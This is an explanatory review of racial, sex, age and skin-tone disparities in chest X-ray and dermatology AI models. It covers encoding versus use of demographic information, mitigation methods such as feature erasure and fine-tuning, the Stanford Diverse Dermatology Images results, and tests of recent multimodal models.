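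Glocker and colleagues found small but statistically significant differences between the features of racial groups after accounting for confounding factors. These differences were larger in a foundation model they examined in a second study. That study covered 127,118 chest X-rays and found that the features related to disease detection differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023).

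### Why encoding need not affect the diagnosis

A diagnostic network usually computes its final score as a weighted sum of its features. Take a hypothetical network with two features. The first, x₁, measures fluid around the lungs. The second, x₂, measures a brightness pattern that averages 0 in one racial group and 1 in another. The disease score is

score = 3x₁ + wx₂

A classifier can predict race from x₂ whatever the value of w. If w is 0, the network encodes race but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. If w is −0.5, patients in the second group score 0.5 lower on average than patients in the first group with the same amount of fluid. This leads to more missed illness only if it moves some ill patients below the decision threshold. The network can also miss more illness in the second group when w is 0, for instance because those patients have less fluid.

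A nonzero weight w on the brightness pattern isn't always harmful. If the pattern comes from the exposure setting and makes fluid look denser than it is, the network needs a negative w to correct for it.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between what a model encodes and what its diagnostic layer uses. Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether diagnostic models use the racial information they encode. They wrote that their study established no new racial disparities in performance, but also that AI models can predict race and "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. They inferred this from two separate findings, that networks can learn to predict race and that diagnostic networks make unequal errors.

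### The evidence for dependence

The most substantial evidence comes from an MIT-led study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. For the earlier preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the task, training method and settings. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in underdiagnosis between groups. For the no-finding label, the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. For fluid around the lungs, it was 0.71 for race.

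The researchers concluded that the networks use demographic information as a shortcut, but the correlations are only consistent with this and do not establish it. For example, a setting that makes a network fit its training data more closely might both strengthen the encoding and widen the gap, without one causing the other. The networks may also encode age because it visibly changes the heart and lungs, which makes it hard to separate a demographic shortcut from ordinary medical information.

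Other findings favour explanations that do not require models to use race as a shortcut. Sutariya and Petersen, citing Glocker and colleagues, note that racial disparities tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the distribution of diseases. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such differences to the shared decision threshold.

A more direct test would change only the patient's race in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) approximates this with an image generator. The generator learns to separate information about race from the rest of the image, then produces versions of each X-ray for different racial groups. A statistical test checks whether the diagnostic scores differ between versions. On synthetic data, the method identified 96.1% of biased models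 but also flagged 22.0% of fair ones. If 10 of 100 models were biased, it would flag nearly all 10 and about 20 of the 90 fair ones, so most of the flagged models would be fair. On the chest X-ray datasets CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, false-alarm rates were about 15% for the least biased models.

The method also assumes that an image consists of a part due to race and an independent part due to everything else. This assumption is hard to justify while nobody knows which features make race predictable. If networks partly recognise race from exposure settings or body build, the generator has to change those too, so a different diagnosis might reflect a real change in how visible the disease is.

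### Corrections at new hospitals

The MIT study also tested several ways of narrowing the gaps. In standard networks trained to detect an enlarged heart, the share of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two training methods could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group for which the network performs worst. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the diagnostic network's features, and penalizes the diagnostic network when those predictions are accurate.

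The corrections had drawbacks that the AUC does not measure. For the no-finding label, networks with smaller error gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration, so a given score was less likely to correspond to the same probability of no finding in each group. Their average precision and F1 scores were also lower.

When Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, accuracy carried over but fairness often did not. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnostic task and demographic trait they examined, networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps on MIMIC-CXR had only a weak positive relation to those elsewhere. One network trained on CheXpert had almost equal underdiagnosis rates for men and women at Stanford. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men,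 leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. A plausible reason is that the link between demographic traits and disease labels varies between hospitals. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advised developers to train models on their own data whenever they have enough, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Small hospitals will often have too little data to do this.

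### Removing demographic information

Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the information about race, so they doubted that developers could make imaging models "colorblind". Studies from 2026 have removed some of that information, usually with a small loss of accuracy, but the effect on racial gaps is inconsistent.

| Method | Prediction of race | Gap between groups | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
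| Cropping to the lungs | AUC 0.62 → 0.59 | Difference in AUC between races: 0.078 → 0.068 | 0.742 → 0.738 |
| Masking everything outside the lung area | AUC 0.62 → 0.57 | Difference in AUC between races: 0.078 → 0.079 | 0.742 → 0.696 |
| Linear erasure, BiomedCLIP | AUC 0.70 → 0.51 | Black–white underdiagnosis gap: 9.5 → 4.4 points | About 0.02 lower |
| Linear erasure, RAD-DINO | AUC 0.80 → 0.54 | Black–white underdiagnosis gap: 10.6 → 9.6 points | About 0.01 lower |
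| Separating disease from demographic features | Accuracy 62% → 59% | Error-rate gap across eight groups: 15.4 → 10.9 points | 0.838 → 0.834 |

Sutariya and Petersen tested cropping and masking on networks they had trained on MIMIC-CXR and applied to CheXpert. Masking removed more information about race than cropping did, but the racial gap did not shrink and accuracy fell noticeably. Cropping did better on both the gap and accuracy, though the improvement was modest. On MIMIC-CXR itself, neither method changed race prediction much, and the racial gap was slightly larger with cropping than without it.

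Askari and Golnari used LEACE, a procedure that alters a model's features so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a chosen trait. They applied it to age, sex and race together on CheXpert and retrained the diagnostic layer. For patients under 40, the underdiagnosis gap relative to the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. These smaller gaps are the clearest sign that diagnoses depend on demographic information, at least for age. With BiomedCLIP, however, patients over 80 went from a lower underdiagnosis rate than the largest group to a higher one.

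The result for race is inconclusive. With BiomedCLIP, the confidence interval for the change in the racial gap included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap hardly changed even though a linear classifier could recover very little about race after the erasure, which suggests that most of that gap had another cause. But the erasure was incomplete. A small neural network could still predict race from the altered RAD-DINO features with an AUC of 0.67, and sex with an AUC of 0.99, so the diagnostic layer, which is a small neural network too, might have used the remaining information. Because Askari and Golnari erased all three traits at once, any change in the racial gap could also be due to the loss of information about age.

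Developers can also narrow gaps between groups without removing anything from the features. *From Detection to Mitigation* describes replacing only a network's final layer with a set of decision trees, which improved overall performance and reduced the differences between groups. However, the study's performance measure tends to be higher where a disease is more common. In CheXpert, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients had the label for an enlarged heart, so even a model that reads both groups' images equally well would probably show some difference.

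Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained one network to produce separate disease and demographic features, with a penalty for any overlap. They also trained it to produce similar disease features for patients who had the same diagnosis but belonged to different groups. The error-rate gap across eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity fell by almost a third, but ethnicity became only slightly harder to predict. The improvement may therefore come more from age and sex, or from the matching of patients with the same diagnosis, than from the loss of information about ethnicity. In the same comparison, DANN, which had succeeded in the MIT study, left the gap slightly larger than standard training did. Sun and colleagues tested all the methods only on CheXpert, so it is unclear whether their improvement would hold at another hospital.

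## How well skin-disease models work on dark and light skin

Researchers still do not know what a network detects when it predicts race from an X-ray, but skin tone is visible in a photograph and changes how disease looks. Redness is a main sign of infection, burns and early pressure sores, but on Fitzpatrick types V and VI it often appears purple, brown or grey, according to *CAMEO* (2026). *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lyme disease, whose bull's-eye rash is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin. A model has to take skin tone into account to classify such signs correctly, so removing it from the model's features, as researchers have tried to do with race in chest X-rays, could well make the diagnoses worse.

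### Skin cancers in 656 photographs

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues introduced Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection of 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. The diagnoses therefore came from examining tissue under a microscope, not from looking at the photographs.

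Two dermatologists assigned each patient's Fitzpatrick skin type using notes from an in-person visit, the lesion photograph and, if available, a photograph of the patient. This is more reliable than estimating skin type from a single image. The dermatologists' judgement differed from the notes in fewer than 1% of cases.

The team found most of the dark-skinned patients by searching for people who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino. They tried to match each lesion on dark skin (types V–VI) with one on light skin (types I–II) that had the same biopsy diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years in age, but the light-skinned patient could be of any race. Both diagnoses also had to fall within the same three-year period, because phone cameras improved over the decade. When no such lesion existed, the team accepted one with a similar diagnosis to keep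 the proportion of cancers the same. They ended up with 49 cancers among 208 light-skin images and 48 among 207 dark-skin images. The other 241 images show types III–IV and are unmatched.

The researchers tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. ModelDerm, which was available online, was trained on images of white and Asian patients. The researchers trained the other two, DeepDerm and HAM 10000, mostly on images of white patients. DeepDerm uses a well-known design from 2017. HAM 10000 uses the same network but was trained only on 10,015 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs. The table gives AUCs.

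| | Original test data | All 656 images | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Types I–II, common diseases | Types V–VI, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three models did far worse on the Stanford images than on their original test data, even on light skin. Doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless, so the benign lesions in this collection are unusually hard to tell from cancer.

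The gaps between light and dark skin are smaller than that general drop, and less certain. Judging by the published confidence intervals, only the HAM 10000 model's gap in AUC is clearly larger than chance would produce. For the other two models, there is stronger evidence of a gap in the share of cancers they found at their usual decision thresholds. ModelDerm found 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm found 69% and 23%. The HAM 10000 model called almost everything benign, so its figures of 2% and 6% are weak evidence about the effect of skin tone.

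ModelDerm and DeepDerm also raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. DeepDerm wrongly flagged 62% of benign lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin. The chest X-ray models showed the same pattern in underserved patients. Differences in how common disease is can't explain the pattern here, because cancer is equally common in the two matched groups. A lower threshold wouldn't help DeepDerm tell cancers from benign lesions on dark skin, where its AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

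The dermatologists were also much worse at recognising cancer on dark skin. By majority vote, they recognised 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin, according to the supplementary results. The main text gives 72% and 59%, but the P-value printed beside those figures fits 84% and 40%.

### What could cause the gap

The matching equalised the number of cancers but not the kinds. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common diagnoses such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. Only 16 of the 48 on dark skin were. The uncommon cancers in the collection include Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin, which a model may hardly have met in training. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of cancers found:

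| | Common cancers, types I–II | Common cancers, types V–VI | Uncommon cancers, types I–II | Uncommon cancers, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 19 of 42 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 32 |
| DeepDerm | 30 of 42 | 5 of 16 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 32 |
| Dermatologists | 39 of 42 | 10 of 16 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 32 |

If the dark-skin cancers had included the same proportions of common and uncommon types as the light-skin ones, the dermatologists would have found about 58% of them at these rates instead of 40%, which removes roughly four tenths of their gap. DeepDerm would have found about 29% instead of 23%, still far below its 69% on light skin. The mix of diseases therefore seems to matter a good deal for the dermatologists and rather little for DeepDerm. These estimates depend on only 16 common cancers on dark skin, so each one changes the detection rate for that group by about six percentage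 points.

The mix of skin conditions in a dataset can affect a model's accuracy more than patients' demographics do. A Google study, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, found that a model's errors were associated with certain categories of skin condition and not with demographic factors. Resampling a set of photographs that patients had taken themselves to match the mix of conditions in the model's development data raised its accuracy from 71% to 79%.

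Labels are another possible cause of the gap. Developers often train skin models on labels that dermatologists assign from photographs. If the three dermatologists in the Stanford study had labelled a training set this way, they would have marked 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as benign, compared with 8 of the 49 on light skin, which would be a severe annotation shift. Biopsies keep these mistakes out of the study's test labels, but they cannot show whether similar mistakes in the training labels harmed the models. Biopsies had also confirmed every cancer in the HAM 10000 training data, and the model trained on that data still did worse on dark skin, so labels made by eye are unlikely to be the only cause.

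Biopsied lesions are also a selected group, because doctors decide what to biopsy and may decide differently for different patients. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, dermatologists were less likely to recommend a biopsy for skin lymphoma on dark skin than on light skin, and more likely to recommend one for eczema. The benign lesions in the two Stanford groups could therefore differ in how suspicious they look, even with the same diagnosis.

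The effect of photography is harder to assess. The three dermatologists gave the light-skin and dark-skin photographs similar quality scores, and matching the photographs by date limited differences between cameras. Rulers and pen marks do not explain DeepDerm's gap, because the model did worse on images that contained them, and fewer of the dark-skin images did. But a general quality score may not reflect poor colour balance or redness that the camera failed to capture. Daneshjou and colleagues mention both as possible reasons for the dermatologists' errors.

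The remaining possible explanation, and the most popular, is that models have too few images of dark skin to learn from. The shortage clearly exists. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined the public collections into one set of more than 1.1 million images and found that only 5.8% were of skin types V–VI.

### Training on more diverse images

Daneshjou and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning, which is further training on new images, would close the gap. They could fine-tune only the two models whose weights they had. They trained these on 60% of the Stanford photographs, used another 20% to choose the best version and tested on the last 20%, repeating the procedure with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM 10000 model reached 0.74 and 0.77. The gap had closed, and both models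 now did better on dark skin than the dermatologists, whose AUC was 0.62.

This is good evidence that photographs of dark skin contain enough information for a model to do as well on them as on photographs of light skin. It is weaker evidence about what the models had been missing, because the new images introduced dark skin, uncommon cancers, phone photographs and biopsy-based labels all at once, and DeepDerm improved considerably on light skin too. The study did not fine-tune a second copy on the light-skin images alone, which would have helped to separate these effects.

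Each test portion also contained only about ten cancers on dark skin, and all 20 splits drew on the same 48 such cancers. The 656 photographs come from 570 patients. The team balanced the splits by skin tone and diagnosis but did not mention keeping each patient's images together. If photographs of the same patient appeared in both the training and test portions, the results would somewhat overstate performance.

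An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), used 440 of the images to test whether better training methods could succeed without diverse data. The team retrained DeepDerm with GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN, three methods meant to even out performance across groups. AUCs were 0.60 to 0.62 on light skin and 0.45 to 0.50 on dark skin, about the same as with ordinary training. The team concluded that the lack of diverse images was the obstacle.

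That conclusion may be right, but DeepDerm's training images had no skin-type labels. The team instead used the methods to even out performance across the five sources of the images, hoping that skin tone varied between them. GroupDRO could close the age gap in the MIT chest X-ray study, where it was given the patients' ages. The failure on skin could therefore come from the missing labels as well as from the missing images.

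Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on images of lighter skin and another on the same number of images of darker skin to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma. The light-skin model did better on every measure, according to the review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. This is a weak reason to doubt that the number of images alone explains the gap in performance, because with only 150 images per set, a difference in the difficulty of the cases could easily have produced the result.

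Developers who lack real photographs can also generate artificial ones. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) describes a method for doing this for a chosen diagnosis and skin tone, and reports gains over ordinary ways of varying the training images. But testing still depends on images of real patients, and each round of testing on the Stanford collection included 41 dark-skin images, of which perhaps ten showed cancer. The paper calls for larger biopsy-confirmed collections.

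### How AI advice affects doctors' own gap

Groh and colleagues tested whether a model that works equally well on all skin tones helps doctors narrow the gap in their diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin. The results, from 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors in 39 countries, were less encouraging than might be expected.

Each doctor saw single photographs from a set of 364, without patient history, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The set covered 46 diseases, most of them inflammatory. The doctors then saw a suggestion from an AI model and could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. The model was about equally accurate on dark skin (58%) and light skin (56%) for the eight main diseases. Some doctors instead received suggestions from a version in which the researchers had replaced 65% of the model's wrong answers with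 right ones, raising its overall accuracy to 84%.

Without advice, dermatologists listed the right disease for 38% of the images and primary-care doctors for 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin (types V–VI) than on light skin (types I–IV in this study). The gap was seven points among primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients. These figures may exaggerate the usual gap, because dermatologists helped pick the eight main diseases as the ones most likely to show a difference.

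Advice from the ordinary model raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses for the eight main diseases from 27% to 36%, and of primary-care doctors' from 13% to 22%. But the primary-care doctors improved less on dark skin than on light skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy by five percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly.

The accuracy gap between skin tones also widened when the researchers counted every diagnosis on a doctor's list, including any suggestion accepted from the model. Accepting a suggestion could add a right answer to that list but not remove one. Since the model was about equally accurate on both skin tones, the primary-care doctors probably rejected more of its correct suggestions on dark skin. Groh and colleagues similarly suggest that primary-care doctors know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

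This was an online exercise in which doctors lacked most of what they would learn from meeting a patient, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched for studies of doctors' accuracy and found only this one on AI advice. Of the 16 studies in their review, 11 found lower accuracy on darker skin, 3 higher accuracy and 2 no significant difference. They rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. None of the studies took place where most patients have dark skin, so it is hard to tell whether doctors lack practice with dark skin or the diseases are harder to recognise on it.

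### Tests of newer models

Results for newer models are mixed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that AI systems still tended to be more accurate on lighter skin (types I–III) than on darker skin (types IV–VI). General-purpose models that can read images have mostly shown a gap for cancer, while some specialised models have shown none.

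In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues gave all 656 Stanford photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026 and asked for three ranked diagnoses. A response scored 3 if the biopsy diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if missing. For cancers, ChatGPT averaged 1.37 on light skin and 0.69 on dark skin, while Gemini averaged 2.10 and 0.65.

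Those are large differences, but the mix of diseases may account for much of them. The scoring required the model to name the disease, or at least its close family, which is harder for a rare cancer. Gemini did as well on types III–IV (2.09) as on types I–II, and uncommon cancers are about equally scarce in those two groups. Its score dropped sharply only for types V–VI, where two thirds of the cancers are uncommon. The mix of benign lesions is much more similar between light and dark skin, and on these ChatGPT scored 0.78 for light skin and 1.02 for dark skin, not a significant difference.

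Bhagwat and colleagues also told the models the patient's skin type, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. Both models flagged far too many benign lesions as possible cancer, 57% for ChatGPT and 77% for Gemini.

GPT-4o, an older model, showed a similar weakness on 324 of the same photographs. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) reports that it ranked melanoma first in 100% of the melanomas on types I–II, 29% on types III–IV and 43% on types V–VI. The confidence intervals imply that these percentages represent 5 of 5, 2 of 7 and 3 of 7 cases. The study found no significant gap between skin types in distinguishing benign from malignant lesions. This study, the tests of ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini, and the original work all use the Stanford collection's 48 dark-skin cancers, so their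 agreement is weaker confirmation than results from three separate groups of patients would be.

Most tests that show no gap on dark skin use Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of about 16,600 images from online atlases. *DermINO* (2025), which describes a foundation model for dermatology, reports stable accuracy across all six skin types on a version of this collection. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compared three models on 3,333 of the images. SkinGPT-R1 scored lowest on type I, the lightest skin, at 41.4%. The medical models MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med scored lowest on type VI, the darkest, at 28.1% and 9.8%.

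So models do not have to perform worse on dark skin, at least on these images. It is less clear whether this holds for skin cancer, because the cancer labels in Fitzpatrick 17k were not confirmed by biopsy, and Daneshjou and colleagues consider the sources of those labels unreliable. As with the chest X-rays, if the labellers and the model both missed a cancer, it would not count as an error.
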